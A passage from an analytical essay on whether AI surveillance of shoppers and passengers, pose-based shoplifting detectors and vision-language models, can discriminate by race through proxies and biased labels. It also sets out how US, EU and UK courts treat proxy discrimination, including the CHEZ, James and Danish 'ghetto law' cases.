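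To show that such a system cannot discriminate by race, the argument needs four premises:

- Race is not an input.
- Race cannot be recovered from the inputs.
- The labels on the training footage do not reflect whom people chose to watch.
- An alert leads to the same response whoever it is about.

Vendors usually defend only the claim that race is not an input, which proves little by itself. The claim that race cannot be recovered from the inputs is much stronger. Let X be everything the software receives about a person. If X is statistically independent of race among a shop's visitors, then so is any score f(X), and people of every race trigger alerts at the same rate, even if the developers chose terrible labels. If race is only left out of the inputs, X may still contain proxies for it, and the labels then help determine whether the model uses them.

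### Race as an input

A bank can delete the race column from its records, but a model that receives ordinary video images also receives skin colour, even if nobody defines it as a variable. Around 2020, AlgorithmWatch found that Google's image labelling service called a thermometer a "tool" in a light-skinned hand and a "gun" in a dark-skinned one, although its programmers had presumably never written a rule about the hand holding an object. Google then changed the system.

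BriefCam's spokesperson also said the company trained its software on people of many races "without minority bias", but declined to provide evidence. A varied training set helps, but it doesn't stop a model from using skin colour if that helps it predict the labels.

Pose-based systems have a better claim to never seeing race. COSKAD receives only the coordinates of 17 points on the body over 12 consecutive images, with no colour. However, other software must first find the person and place the points using ordinary images. *FACET* (2023), a test of fairness in computer vision, reports one person detector's results on a ten-step scale of skin tone. When even a loosely fitting box around the person counted as a success, the detector missed 1.0% of people with the lightest skin and 1.8% of those with the darkest. On a stricter measure that rewards tight boxes, it scored 85.4 for the lightest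 skin and 82.8 for the darkest.

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), however, compared eight pedestrian detectors for self-driving cars and found that on average they missed light-skinned and dark-skinned people about equally often. They missed children far more often than adults, probably because children are smaller in the picture. *Introducing FHIBE* describes FHIBE, a collection of more than 10,000 images of nearly 2,000 people from over 80 countries and areas, which Sony's research arm, Sony AI, released in 2025. Its developers tested models on person detection, pose estimation and other tasks, and reported in *FHIBE* that the models tended to do better on younger and lighter-skinned people, though the results varied by model and task.

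A missed person triggers no alert, so a detector that performs poorly on a group can spare its members alerts. If pose software misplaces the points of a person's skeleton, the effect could be the opposite. COSKAD scores a movement by its distance from the centre of the movements it learned as normal. Flaborea and colleagues show that pose software sometimes misplaces the points when a person is small in the picture or partly hidden. If the points jump about, an ordinary movement may look unusual. A long, loose coat that hides the knees might cause such errors, and the wearer could then trigger more alerts from a system that has no data on clothing, though this possible bias has not been measured.

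Body shape may matter too. Harvey, Moss and colleagues (2026), in *Context and Symmetry in Auditing*, point out that modern motion capture relies largely on measurements of a few thin male cadavers, and that its estimates are less accurate for other bodies. Their work concerns quantities such as forearm length, whereas a shop's detector mainly needs to track hand movements, so the effect there could be smaller.

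### What a stick figure reveals

Software can often tell a man from a woman using only the movement of 25 points on the body. In *Anonymization for Skeleton Action Recognition*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2021) used recordings of 100 people doing everyday activities, half of them in their twenties and half aged between 64 and 88. They trained models to identify sex from some people's joint positions and tested them on the others. Using a second set of recordings, they checked whether models could recognise 40 known people from a new camera angle.

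Other researchers have used outlines of people walking, which show more of a person's build than a stick figure does. Do (2019), in *Real-time and robust multiple-view gender classification using gait features in video surveillance*, inferred sex from outlines after removing areas with bags and coats. Zhang, Wang and Bhanu (2010), in *Ethnicity Classification Based on Gait Using Multi-view Fusion*, tried to tell apart two groups, 26 people from China and Korea and ten from Venezuela. Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues (2026), in *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident*, used data from motion sensors worn on the body. They tested whether models that recognise people by their walk also reveal sex in their internal descriptions of each walker.

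| Inferred | From | Accuracy | Accuracy by guessing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Joint positions | 87% | 50% | Moon and colleagues |
| Which of 40 people | Joint positions | 80% | 2.5% | Moon and colleagues |
| Sex | Outlines | 98.8% | At least 50% | Do |
| Sex | Worn motion sensors | 50–70%, depending on the model | 50% | Khan and colleagues |
| East Asian or South American | Outlines from seven cameras | 84.4% | 72% | Zhang and colleagues |
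| East Asian or South American | Outlines from the best single camera | 74.4% | 72% | Zhang and colleagues |

Pose data can clearly reveal sex, at least in good recordings. Moon and colleagues used depth sensors that measure joints in three dimensions, and a ceiling camera in a crowded shop will do worse. Pose data can probably reveal age too. Khan and colleagues cite earlier work by Rasnayaka and Sim, who predicted age, height and weight from worn sensors.

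The evidence on ethnicity is much weaker. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues used 180 walks, five per person, and always answering "East Asian" would have been right for 72% of them. The best single camera classified about 134 walks correctly, only four more than that constant answer. All seven cameras together classified about 152 correctly, but few shops film a customer from seven angles at once. The outlines may also have reflected clothing or build.

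Average gait differs between countries. *Relationship between gait parameter and spinal sagittal profiles in asymptomatic subjects*, a medical study, cites measurements in which Asian volunteers walked more slowly and took shorter strides than Germans. It also cites a difference in speed between Germans and Swedes, so nationality or local habit may explain more of the variation than race does. *Trait of Gait* (2019), a survey of research on recognising people by their walk, lists ethnic differences among the least explored questions. Nobody can say with much confidence how well pose data separates Black from white shoppers who live in the same city.

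Models differ in how much of this information they keep. Khan and colleagues compared several models on the same recordings of 53 people walking. Sex could be inferred from one model's descriptions with 70.4% accuracy and from another's with 50.6%, barely better than chance, although the second model still recognised people fairly well.

Developers can also try to remove the information. Moon and colleagues trained one network to shift the joints slightly so that a second network would predict the person's sex or identity less accurately, while a third could still recognise the action. The second network's accuracy fell greatly and the third's fell only a little, though stronger protection generally made actions harder to recognise.

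"Pose-only" products may keep more than poses. *Exploring Pose-Based Anomaly Detection for Retail Security* (Rashvand, Alinezhad Noghre and colleagues, 2025) introduced PoseLift, a collection of pose data from a US shop. The data also includes a track number for each person and a box marking their position, which are enough to work out how long someone stood at a shelf. Weak cues like this can combine into a strong proxy for race.

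### Whose thefts are in the footage

A developer who wants real examples of theft has to get them from shops, which have footage only of thefts that someone noticed. Jerome Williams, a Rutgers University professor quoted by VentureBeat, said "the people who get caught for shoplifting is not an indication of who's shoplifting".

Norris and Armstrong, in *CCTV and the Social Structuring of Surveillance* (1999), used a two-year study of British control rooms to examine whom camera operators choose to watch. The operators could not follow everyone on a busy street. According to The Independent, they picked out nearly 900 people or groups, nearly four in ten of them for "no obvious reason". *The suspicious eye*, by the same researchers, reports that nine in ten targets were men and four in ten were teenagers, and that operators also targeted people who looked lost or confused.

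Statewatch's *UK*, a review of Norris and Armstrong's book, reports that Black people were more than one and a half times as likely as white people to become targets in an inner-city area, and two and a half times as likely in a county town. It also reports that operators were twice as likely to watch Black people for no apparent reason. The ratios are approximate because Norris and Armstrong had to estimate the racial mix of the people using each area, but their estimates were cautious.

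The operators' surveillance led to 45 police deployments and about 20 arrests. If a developer labelled footage as suspicious whenever an operator had followed someone, the model would directly learn the operators' habits. Arrests are a stricter label, but operators can only help police arrest people they have watched.

The operators' choices date from the 1990s. More recently, *Proactive monitoring and operator discretion* (Piza and Moton, 2023) observed police camera operators in Newark, New Jersey. The operators' decisions depended partly on whether they recognised someone as a previous suspect and whether the camera covered a commercial area. A known suspect who attracts more attention is also more likely to appear in new footage, whether or not they offend more than others.

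An invented example shows how this can affect a model that receives only poses. Two groups of 1,000 shoppers each include 20 thieves. Guards watch the first group more closely and notice six of its thefts, but only two of the second group's. The first group then supplies three quarters of the theft clips, although both groups steal equally often. If thieves in the first group mostly use the front pocket of a hooded top, and those in the second mostly use a handbag, a model trained on the clips mainly learns to recognise a hand moving towards a front pocket. It will catch more thieves in the first group, but also flag more of that group's honest shoppers when they put their phones away. Removing skin colour does not prevent this, because the bias is in the movements that the guards collected.

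RetailS, a real dataset, has some of these problems. Yao, Rashvand and colleagues (2026) present it in *From Offline to Periodic Adaptation for Pose-Based Shoplifting Detection in Real-world Retail* and say it captures "unbiased shoplifting behavior". The shop's security team took the dataset's 53 clips of real thefts from two years of recordings. But Yao and colleagues also cite an estimate that shops apprehend shoplifters in only about 2% of cases, and the other 98% may look quite different.

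The researchers used the real thefts only for testing. They trained their models on nearly 20 million images of normal shopping and on thefts that researchers acted out. The guards' choices therefore did not affect the theft examples used in training, but the test on real thefts measures how well a model finds the kind of theft that staff already notice. Any theft that nobody noticed during the ten days of "normal" recording also counts as normal shopping, so the models may learn to ignore the kinds of theft that guards miss.

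Yao and colleagues' system also retrains itself once or twice a day on images it has scored as normal. It could therefore keep scoring a regular customer with an unusual gait as abnormal indefinitely, because it filters out the images that would correct the score. Yao and colleagues fix the threshold and mix in a constant share of theft examples to stop bias from growing. That should limit drift, but the system would still exclude that customer's images from retraining.

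Using actors to stage thefts avoids the problem of who gets caught, but it can introduce other problems. Rashvand and colleagues note that only boys performed the thefts in an earlier collection of 900 videos. AiFi, a company that makes technology for shops without checkouts, told VentureBeat that it uses simulated shoppers and can vary their hair, colour, clothing and body shape at random. If simulated thieves and honest shoppers are equally varied, appearance cannot predict the label, but someone still has to decide how the simulated thieves move.

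### After the alert

A detector may work on stick figures, but Veesion sends staff a video that shows the shopper's skin, clothes and age. Even if the detector is fair, staff can still discriminate when they decide whom to confront and whom to let go.

VentureBeat describes a 2006 study of toy shops in which middle-class white women often received preferential treatment, and staff never called the police on them even when they were aggressive. McCahill studied camera operators in two shopping centres in a northern British city, where 88% of the people they targeted were in their teens or twenties. When a guard went to deal with a group of teenagers, someone had to leave half the time. Neither study involved automatic alerts, but staff in both used discretion that an alert would not remove.

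Software can also make people more willing to intervene. Computer Weekly reports that researchers Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray watched police use live face recognition and saw that officers tended to approach people the system had flagged, even when the match was wrong. They call this a "presumption to intervene". If the presumption also applies to behaviour alerts, a group with more false alerts will have more unwanted encounters, even if every officer treats every alert alike.

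Human judgement can also reduce a disparity. Harvey and colleagues cite a study of a tool that scores reports of child neglect and abuse. Caseworkers offset some of the racial bias in the scores by following the tool's advice selectively. A shop assistant who knows the regular customers might do the same by ignoring an alert about someone who always takes a long time.

### Asking a model whether to call the police

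The argument about stick figures does not apply to vision-language models, which usually receive the whole picture. In an early test, reported in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) gave 928 videos from Amazon's Ring home-security cameras to GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet. They asked each model whether a crime was happening and whether to call the police. People labelled the activity, the time of day, and the sex and skin tone of the person shown, and the researchers added census data on the neighbourhood.

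About 39% of the videos showed a crime. The models nearly always answered that there was no crime or gave an ambiguous reply, but they still recommended calling the police for 20% to 45% of the videos, varying by model. So their recommendations depended little on their answers about whether there was a crime.

The skin tone of the person in the video had no significant effect on whether the models recommended calling the police, but the neighbourhood did. After adjustment for other factors, some models were less likely to recommend it in mostly white areas, although nobody had told them where the cameras were and the videos showed little beyond the front door. The models may have responded to the house or the street, which would make these a proxy for the residents' race. But residents chose which videos to share, and those in different areas may have shared different kinds of incident that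 the labels did not distinguish.

In a 2025 test with FHIBE, researchers asked models what crimes people in photographs might have committed. The models gave toxic answers more often for people with darker skin, people of African or Asian ancestry, and people who use the pronoun "he", according to Dataconomy's *Sony AI launches world's first ethical bias benchmark for AI images* (2025). Skin tone may have mattered here, and not in the doorbell videos, because the question invited an accusation. This method would not work on a shop system that returns only "suspicious" or "normal", because there is no wording to analyse. A tester would have to compare how often the system flags people from different groups who do the same thing.

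The three models in the doorbell study are long out of date, and FHIBE consists of still images, so neither result shows how often a current model in a shop would flag a Black customer and a white customer for the same movement. Newer models may well be better at recognising what people are doing, but that alone would not make their judgements of suspicion equal across racial groups.

### What pose-only input removes

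A detector that receives only joint positions cannot respond directly to skin colour, facial features, hairstyle or the colour of a hooded top. That rules out some of the most obvious ways for a model to learn racial bias, and it seems to reduce accuracy very little. In Yao and colleagues' comparison of published results on a standard collection of campus videos, the best pose-based detector scored 85.9 and the best image-based one 85.2, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. A shop choosing between the two kinds therefore has a good reason to prefer a pose-based detector.

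Pose data also omits the objects people are holding. A stick figure whose hand moves to a pocket could be holding a pack of razors or a phone. Passing images to a vision-language model, as Intel's design does, may well clear an innocent shopper, but it also lets the system see skin colour and clothing again.

There is little direct evidence on products in use. None of the vendors and cities that Kayser-Bril contacted had audited whether their systems produced the same results for everyone. A spokesperson for the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights knew of no assessment of how police computer vision affects fundamental rights. Those answers are several years old, but vendors' more recent figures, such as the share of Veesion's alerts that are relevant, are not broken down by group either.

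Anonymising surveillance data can make it harder to test for racial bias. Rashvand and colleagues present PoseLift as a way to address both privacy and bias, and they removed the original images to protect shoppers. Outside researchers who receive only bounding boxes, track numbers and joint positions cannot tell what race a flagged person is, so they cannot check whether the detector flags honest shoppers from one group more often than those from another.

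## When using a proxy counts as direct discrimination

Whether a court treats a rule as direct or indirect discrimination often decides the case. A shop accused of indirect discrimination can try to justify its rule, for instance by showing that it prevents theft. Direct discrimination generally has no such defence in the EU and the UK. In the US, a government that classifies people by race has to show that its rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds.

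A court can find direct discrimination even when a rule refers to a feature such as headscarves or waiting times rather than to race or religion. It can do so if someone chose the feature because of what it reveals about a group, or if the feature is so close to the protected characteristic that using one amounts to using the other.

### United States

The US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection binds governments, including police forces and public transport operators, but not private shops. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the Washington, DC, police challenged a verbal skills test that Black candidates failed about four times as often as white candidates. The Supreme Court held that unequal results alone do not violate the guarantee. The applicants also had to show a discriminatory purpose.

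Officials rarely write down a discriminatory purpose. In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), a mostly white Chicago suburb had refused to rezone land for racially mixed housing. The Court listed evidence that can reveal a purpose: the effect of a decision, its history, the events leading up to it, departures from normal practice, and what officials said at the time. If a transport operator switched on an alert for hoods a week after a manager complained by email about Black teenagers, the email would be such evidence. Race need only be one motivating factor, but the government can still win by proving that it would have made the same decision without considering race. The suburb won because the challengers failed to show that race was a motivating factor.

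Under *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a government has a discriminatory purpose only if it acts "because of" a policy's unequal effect, not merely "in spite of" it. The US Supreme Court upheld Massachusetts's preference for military veterans in public jobs, although more than 98% of the state's veterans were men, because the state had not adopted it to disadvantage women. A police force that knows its loitering alert mostly flags Black passengers, but keeps it for some other reason, has no discriminatory purpose in this sense.

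Shoppers have to rely on statutes, which leave gaps. A federal law from 1866 prohibits racial discrimination in contracts, including purchases, but the shopper must prove intent, and the law does not cover religion. The 1964 ban on religious discrimination in public places covers hotels, restaurants and theatres but not most shops. If a shop flags a customer for wearing a headscarf, the customer therefore usually depends on state law.

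American courts have also treated some neutral criteria as equivalent to the protected characteristic. Oklahoma once required voters to pass a literacy test but exempted people who had been entitled to vote on 1 January 1866, and their descendants. The Constitution did not prohibit racial exclusion from voting until 1870, so the exemption helped white people and hardly any Black people. In *Guinn v. United States* (1915), the Supreme Court could find no other reason for the date and struck the exemption down. In *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000), the Court held that ancestry was a proxy for race in Hawaii elections open only to descendants of people who lived on the islands in 1778.

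Justice Scalia gave the best-known example in *Bray v. Alexandria Women's Health Clinic* (1993): "A tax on wearing yarmulkes is a tax on Jews." If a rule targets something that mainly one group does, and there is no sensible reason to object to it, a court can presume that the aim was to harm the group. In *Bray*, which concerned protesters who blocked abortion clinics, the Court declined to presume hostility to women because people may oppose abortion for other reasons. A shop that targets headscarves could similarly argue that they hide a face or stolen goods.

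Two appeals courts have described how closely a proxy must match a protected characteristic. In *McWright v. Alexander* (1992), the Seventh Circuit gave the example of grey hair. A few young people have it, but it matches age closely enough that an employer who rejects grey-haired applicants is rejecting them for their age. *Pacific Shores Properties v. City of Newport Beach* (2013) concerned a Californian city that had restricted group homes, allegedly to keep out homes for recovering addicts, whom disability law protects. The Ninth Circuit wrote that a criterion can be so closely associated with a group that using it amounts to open discrimination. It also held that a city can't escape liability by harming some other people along with its target.

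These cases set no percentage, and they are not fully consistent. Many Jews do not wear yarmulkes, so Scalia's remark makes sense only if a proxy can miss a large part of the group. In *Geduldig v. Aiello* (1974), however, the Supreme Court held that California's disability insurance did not distinguish by sex when it excluded normal pregnancy, because the people who were not pregnant included women as well as men. By the same reasoning, a headscarf rule would not distinguish by religion, because many Muslims do not wear headscarves. The Court left an exception for distinctions that are merely a pretext for discrimination.

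### The Attorney General's memorandum

In July 2025 the US Attorney General sent federal agencies *Guidance for Recipients of Federal Funding Regarding Unlawful Discrimination* (2025), which explains when a proxy is unlawful. The guidance is largely a warning against diversity programmes and was not written with cameras in mind. Its test for proxies depends on intent. An organisation uses an unlawful proxy if it selects a neutral criterion because the criterion correlates with a protected characteristic or can replace it, or if it adopts the criterion to advantage or disadvantage people based on that characteristic.

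The examples all concern efforts to include more people from particular groups. In one, a university asks job applicants about "lived experience" in a way that really assesses their race. In another, an organisation recruits in certain areas mainly because of their racial or ethnic composition. In a third, a programme asks applicants to describe obstacles they have overcome and favours stories tied to a protected characteristic.

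The same test applies when the purpose is to watch a group more closely. If a federally funded police force puts loitering alerts in certain neighbourhoods because of who lives there, it has chosen those areas for the same reason as the recruiter in the memorandum. It would need to show a different reason, such as the number of reported robberies.

The Office of the Attorney General also advises organisations to "rigorously evaluate and document" whether neutral criteria are proxies before adopting them, and to record legitimate reasons for any that might correlate with a protected characteristic. This is good advice for anyone setting a dwell-time limit. Transport for London could cite how people behave before suicide attempts as a reason for some of its limits, but an operator who kept the default would have none to cite. The recommendations are not binding, and the memorandum cannot change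 what the statutes mean, but the Office warns in it that organisations could lose federal grants over unlawful practices.

The memorandum is less clear about what to do once an evaluation finds a problem. If a transport operator raises its limit specifically to even out alerts between racial groups, race has influenced its choice of a neutral rule. The memorandum warns that "intent to influence demographic representation" risks breaking the law, although that warning is about places in programmes, not alerts. The Fourth Circuit was more permissive in *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), where it upheld race-neutral admissions rules at a selective Virginia school even though the board had wanted a more diverse intake. An operator would face less legal risk if the old limit had also produced many useless alerts, since that is a reason to raise it whatever the effect on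 any group.

### European Union

EU law prohibits direct discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin in shops and services, and discrimination can be direct without hostility. The leading case resembles a surveillance case because a company treated a whole neighbourhood as likely thieves. The Bulgarian electricity supplier CHEZ normally installed meters at a height where customers could read them, but in a mainly Roma district it put them about six metres up, saying that people there had tampered with meters and stolen electricity.

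In its 2015 judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that the practice was direct discrimination if CHEZ had introduced or kept it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most people in the district. In a presentation on the court's case law, *Discrimination on grounds of racial or ethnic origin*, Math (2026) picks out two points that matter for camera systems. The practice was offensive in itself because it suggested that Roma as a whole were potential offenders. The complainant, Ms Nikolova, wasn't Roma, but she could still claim because she suffered the same treatment on account of her neighbours' origin. A white customer could make a similar argument against a shop that used stricter alerts because most of its customers were Black.

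The court took a narrower approach in *Jyske Finans* (2017). A Danish lender asked for extra proof of identity from customers born outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association, including Ismar Huskic, a Danish citizen born in Bosnia. The court found no direct discrimination, because people born in the same country can belong to different ethnic groups and country of birth alone does not establish ethnic origin. It found no indirect discrimination either, because nobody had shown that the rule disadvantaged a particular ethnic group.

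### The Danish housing cases

The court was able to reconsider in a case about a Danish housing law. The law ranks housing areas by unemployment, education, crime and income. If an area does badly on at least two of these measures for five years, and more than half of its residents are "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants", it becomes a "transformation area". Its landlord must then reduce the share of public family housing, if necessary by ending leases. An area with the same social problems but fewer non-Western residents is exempt.

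Denmark argued that the category "non-Western" had no connection with ethnic origin. It relied on *Jyske Finans* and pointed out that the category covers 88% of the world's population, as Math reports. The CJEU rejected much of this reasoning in *Slagelse Almennyttige Boligselskab*, a Grand Chamber judgment of 18 December 2025. The court explained in its press summary, *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), that ethnic origin depends on several factors, including nationality, religion, language and background. A general criterion can be inseparable from ethnic origin even if it covers many ethnic groups, and evidence of the lawmakers' reasons can help to show this.

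The Danish category combined a person's country of birth, their parents' birthplace and nationality, and a list of countries that Denmark considers Western. The court therefore had several factors before it, but it repeated that a single factor, such as country of birth, is never enough. De Vries and Ganty (2026), in *Race, Housing, and the Limits of EU Anti-Discrimination Law*, criticise this as a loophole, because people often discriminate based on one marker, such as a surname or skin colour.

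Their criticism applies to cameras too, though a claimant has another route. Math summarises the court's position as being that direct discrimination exists if a consideration relating to ethnic origin determined the decision to treat people differently. A shop could base its rule on a single garment and still discriminate directly if it chose the garment for that reason. In the Roermond project, a Romanian number plate would not establish anyone's ethnic origin. However, the internal police study that linked "mobile banditry" to Roma is the kind of background document that could show why the police had included the plate. (The EU directive covers goods, services, housing and work, so it is doubtful whether it would apply to a police stop.)

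*Slagelse* also lowers the threshold for what counts as worse treatment. De Vries and Ganty point out that a higher risk of losing a lease was enough, even if the tenant never lost it. Atalay (2026) argues in *When Context Disappears* that the court should not have separated the risk of eviction from the stigma of the label, because the stigma made the evictions seem justified. By analogy, a customer could argue that an alert is worse treatment even before a guard acts on it, since it raises the risk of a confrontation and labels the customer suspicious. A court may be harder to persuade when the risk is a few questions in a shop rather than the loss of a home.

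The Court of Justice interprets EU law but leaves national courts to decide the dispute. De Vries and Ganty thought it had left them "very little to no room" to find that the Danish law did not discriminate directly. On 23 November 2026, however, Denmark's Supreme Court (Højesteret) found that using the category was neither direct nor indirect discrimination, according to its notice *Om forskelsbehandling på grund af etnicitet* (2026).

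The ruling concerned Nøjsomhed, a housing area in Helsingør that the government had put on its "ghetto list" in 2018. B.T.'s *Højesteret* (2026) reports that the housing association adopted a plan in 2019 to lose the label and told tenants in seven stairwells in January 2020 that they would have to move. The association ended 91 leases, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Danish court backs 'ghetto law' evictions, hard line stance on immigration*, a Reuters story. The Supreme Court considered the non-Western category neutral and not a measure of ethnic origin. It therefore held that even aiming to reduce the non-Western share to 50% would not have been direct discrimination. On indirect discrimination, it found no evidence that the evictions had put particular ethnic groups at a disadvantage.

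Larsen (2026) reports in *Almen Modstand* that the judges also noted that the association had no information on its tenants' nationality or ethnicity. Peter Iversen, a tenants' spokesman, found the reasoning baffling. Camera companies use much the same defence, but it is a weak answer to a claim about a proxy. CHEZ didn't need to know each customer's ethnicity either, because it knew which district was mainly Roma.

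The Danish ruling is hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's statement that a broad category can still be ethnic. Frederik Waage, a law professor at the University of Southern Denmark, told Reuters that the EU judgment had given Danish courts some leeway, which they were taking full advantage of. The tenants' lawyer, Eddie Khawaja, thought the Supreme Court had looked more at the law's wording than at its use in practice.

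The Danish ruling did not decide the cases referred to the Court of Justice, which came from the Eastern High Court and concern tenants in Slagelse and Copenhagen. In its referral, the Eastern High Court (2023) mentioned the Supreme Court's seven cases separately and noted that the Supreme Court had paused them in December 2022. The ruling also doesn't bind courts in other EU countries, which must follow *Slagelse* itself. But it shows that a national court can treat a criterion based on people's birth and descent as neutral. A claimant who objects to a rule about hoods would have a much weaker connection to ethnicity to rely on.

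### United Kingdom

British courts apply a stricter test to criteria that nobody chose for a discriminatory reason. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council swimming pool gave free admission to people who had reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, so she got in free and he paid 75p. The council only wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords found direct sex discrimination, by three votes to two, because Mr James would have got in free if he had been a woman.

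Pension age was a perfect proxy for sex among people aged 60 to 64. Weerts and colleagues call the resulting test "exact correspondence". Everyone whom the criterion disadvantages must belong to the protected group, though some members of the group may be unaffected. The pool's use of pension age, for example, disadvantaged only men aged 60 to 64.

In *Lee v Ashers Baking Company* (2018), a Belfast bakery refused to make a cake with the words "Support Gay Marriage". The Supreme Court found no direct discrimination on grounds of sexual orientation, because the bakers objected to the message, not the customer, and would have refused it to anyone. Support for gay marriage wasn't a proxy for being gay either, since people of every sexual orientation support it. This test requires an exact match between the proxy and the protected characteristic, so even a substantial overlap would not have been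 enough.

The overlap between a proxy and a protected characteristic matters much less if someone acts on a stereotype. In 2001 British immigration officers began questioning passengers at Prague Airport before they boarded flights to the UK, to stop people who intended to claim asylum. Nearly all the Czech citizens who claimed asylum in Britain were Roma. The officers questioned Roma longer and more sceptically than others, and were about 400 times as likely to refuse them. In 2004 the House of Lords ruled that this was direct race discrimination.

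Lady Hale said that the law entitles people to be treated as individuals, not on the assumption that they resemble others in their group. This answered any argument by the government that the officers' suspicion had a statistical basis. A shop therefore could not defend a rule aimed at an ethnic group with figures showing that the group steals more. Even if the generalisation were true, the guard's or manager's reason for suspicion would still be the person's ethnic group.

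### Headscarves, hoods and ten minutes

Suppose a shop or transport operator writes one of three rules for its surveillance software, and staff follow anyone the software flags. The table shows when the rule itself would probably be direct discrimination. The EU column covers only the ban on ethnic discrimination in shops and services.

| Rule | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
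| Flag headscarves | Probably, where a law covers religion | If ethnic origin was a reason for the rule | If religion was a reason for the rule, and perhaps otherwise |
| Flag hoods | If race was a reason for the rule | If ethnic origin was a reason for the rule | If race was a reason for the rule |
| Flag anyone who stays ten minutes | If race was a reason for the rule | If ethnic origin was a reason for the rule | If race was a reason for the rule |

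A headscarf resembles the yarmulke in Scalia's example. In the earlier invented example, 93% of the people who wore one belonged to the religious group. An American court could well accept that as a close match, like the one between grey hair and age. On a literal reading, the headscarf would fail the British test because the other 7% of wearers were outside the group, and some of them might have worn it to keep off the rain. A rule that specifically described a Muslim headscarf would come much closer to exact correspondence. A shop with such a rule would also struggle to explain its choice without mentioning religion, and the Prague Airport reasoning would then apply.

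The headscarf is the best proxy of the three, but EU law gives the weakest protection against its use. The law on shops does not cover religion, as the section on clothing explained, and religion is only one of the factors that make up ethnic origin. To claim ethnic discrimination, the customer would need evidence that the shop associated headscarves with, say, Turkish or Somali people. She could also argue sex discrimination, which EU law does cover in shops. Nearly everyone the rule flags is a woman, and this customer would probably not wear a headscarf if she were a man. The outcome would be uncertain, because courts have mostly treated headscarf rules as a matter of religion.

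Hoods are not closely tied to any protected group. In the earlier example, more than three quarters of the people in hooded tops were outside the group, so a claimant would have to show why the shop chose the rule. If a chain used the alert only in shops in mainly Black districts, that could be enough under *CHEZ* to make the chain prove that the districts' ethnic make-up had nothing to do with its decision. In the US, the same pattern would be evidence of intent, but a court would want further evidence unless the pattern was extreme. Hoods may indicate youth better than race, but British law on age discrimination in services protects only adults, so it would not help a 15-year-old.

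The ten-minute limit is the easiest to defend, because it is obvious why an operator might want to know about someone who stays on a platform for a long time. All three legal systems would treat the limit as neutral unless the operator had chosen it, or the location, to target a group. Even a neutral limit could still be unlawful because of its effects.

Staff who respond to the same alert by helping white passengers and removing Black ones discriminate directly, even if the rule behind the alert is neutral. American law has recognised this since *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886). San Francisco required a permit for laundries in wooden buildings, and officials refused about 200 Chinese applicants while granting permits to nearly all other applicants. The ordinance did not mention race, but the Supreme Court found that officials had applied it in a discriminatory way.

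### When a model has learned the proxy

A court can ask the person who wrote a rule to explain it. But a trained model may give someone a higher suspicion score for wearing a headscarf even though nobody decided that it should. Weerts and colleagues argue that this can still be direct discrimination under EU law, because the law does not require intent. They acknowledge that the argument would not work in the US, where a claimant generally has to show a discriminatory purpose or an explicit classification.

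Direct discrimination can take two forms. In one, a protected characteristic influences a person's thinking, consciously or not. In the other, the criterion itself is inseparable from the characteristic, so a court need not examine anyone's thinking. In *Dekker* (1990), for example, the Court of Justice held that an employer who rejects a woman because she is pregnant discriminates directly on grounds of sex. The US Supreme Court had taken nearly the opposite view of pregnancy in *Geduldig* (1974).

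Weerts and colleagues apply this second kind to software in two steps. The model must contain a feature, or a combination of features, with an "inextricable link" to the protected characteristic, and that feature must have significantly influenced the worse result. To test the link, they ask whether the person would have had the feature but for the characteristic. A Muslim woman can argue that she would not wear a headscarf but for her religion, whereas a shopper could hardly argue that they would not wear a hooded top but for their race.

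In an invented example, a shop's model sends an alert at 60 points and has learned to add 15 points for a headscarf. One day, 200 customers wear headscarves. Without the added points, ten of them would score 60 or more, 12 would score between 45 and 59, and the rest would score less. The headscarf therefore causes 12 alerts. The ten highest-scoring customers would have triggered alerts anyway, so they have a much weaker claim, even though the model added points to their scores too.

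A decision is not direct discrimination just because a protected characteristic played some part in the events that led to it. In one of Weerts and colleagues' examples, a woman who works at a women-only gym steals from a bag in the changing room. She could enter the room only because she is a woman, but her employer dismisses her for the theft. Likewise, a model that flags a customer for slipping razors into her sleeve does not directly discriminate by religion just because she is wearing a headscarf.

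### Objections to the argument

Most learned proxies overlap only partly with a protected group. Suppose the model in the example also sends 300 alerts about customers without headscarves. Only 22 of its 322 alerts, or 7%, then concern headscarf wearers, so the full list of flagged people does not correspond with religion. The claimant must persuade the court to treat the 15 points as a separate criterion. That approach seems right, because in *James* the Lords looked at pension age, not at everyone who paid to swim. But about one of the 12 customers might still be wearing the scarf for a non-religious reason, which would defeat the exact correspondence required in Britain.

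The Court of Justice is more flexible. Weerts and colleagues rely on *WABE*, in which a ban on only large signs could be direct discrimination even though some people wear such signs for political reasons. But the court has not explained how much mismatch between a proxy and a protected characteristic it will accept, and Weerts and colleagues conclude that direct discrimination seems to require a nearly certain link between the two, not just a correlation.

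The inseparability requirement excludes many of the proxies a model is likely to learn. Several weak cues can together form a strong proxy, but no single fact explains why members of a group would have all of them. Even a proxy that perfectly predicts group membership may not qualify. In the US census data that Weerts and colleagues examined, all 23 people born in Laos were in the "Asian-Pac-Islander" category. They doubt that a court would accept birth in Laos as inseparable from race, because 23 people are a small sample, there is no clear reason why race would determine birthplace, and accepting it would conflict with *Jyske Finans*. They think courts are likely to accept at least some combinations of features, but no one knows how complicated those combinations can be.

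*James* counts against another objection, which is that direct discrimination is about reasons and a model has none. *CHEZ* did concern the company's reasons for raising the meters, and the Prague Airport case concerned what the officers believed about Roma. But the council in *James* had no view about men, and it lost because of the criterion it used, a pension age that Parliament had set. A shop that adopts a headscarf penalty learned by a model is also choosing to apply a criterion produced elsewhere, so it can arguably discriminate in the same way.

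The objection is stronger when the link is loose. A court could then find direct discrimination only by examining someone's reasoning, perhaps that of the guards who flagged the training clips as suspicious. Weerts and colleagues leave such cases aside because judges have decided them intuitively, without setting out a test that anyone could apply to a model.

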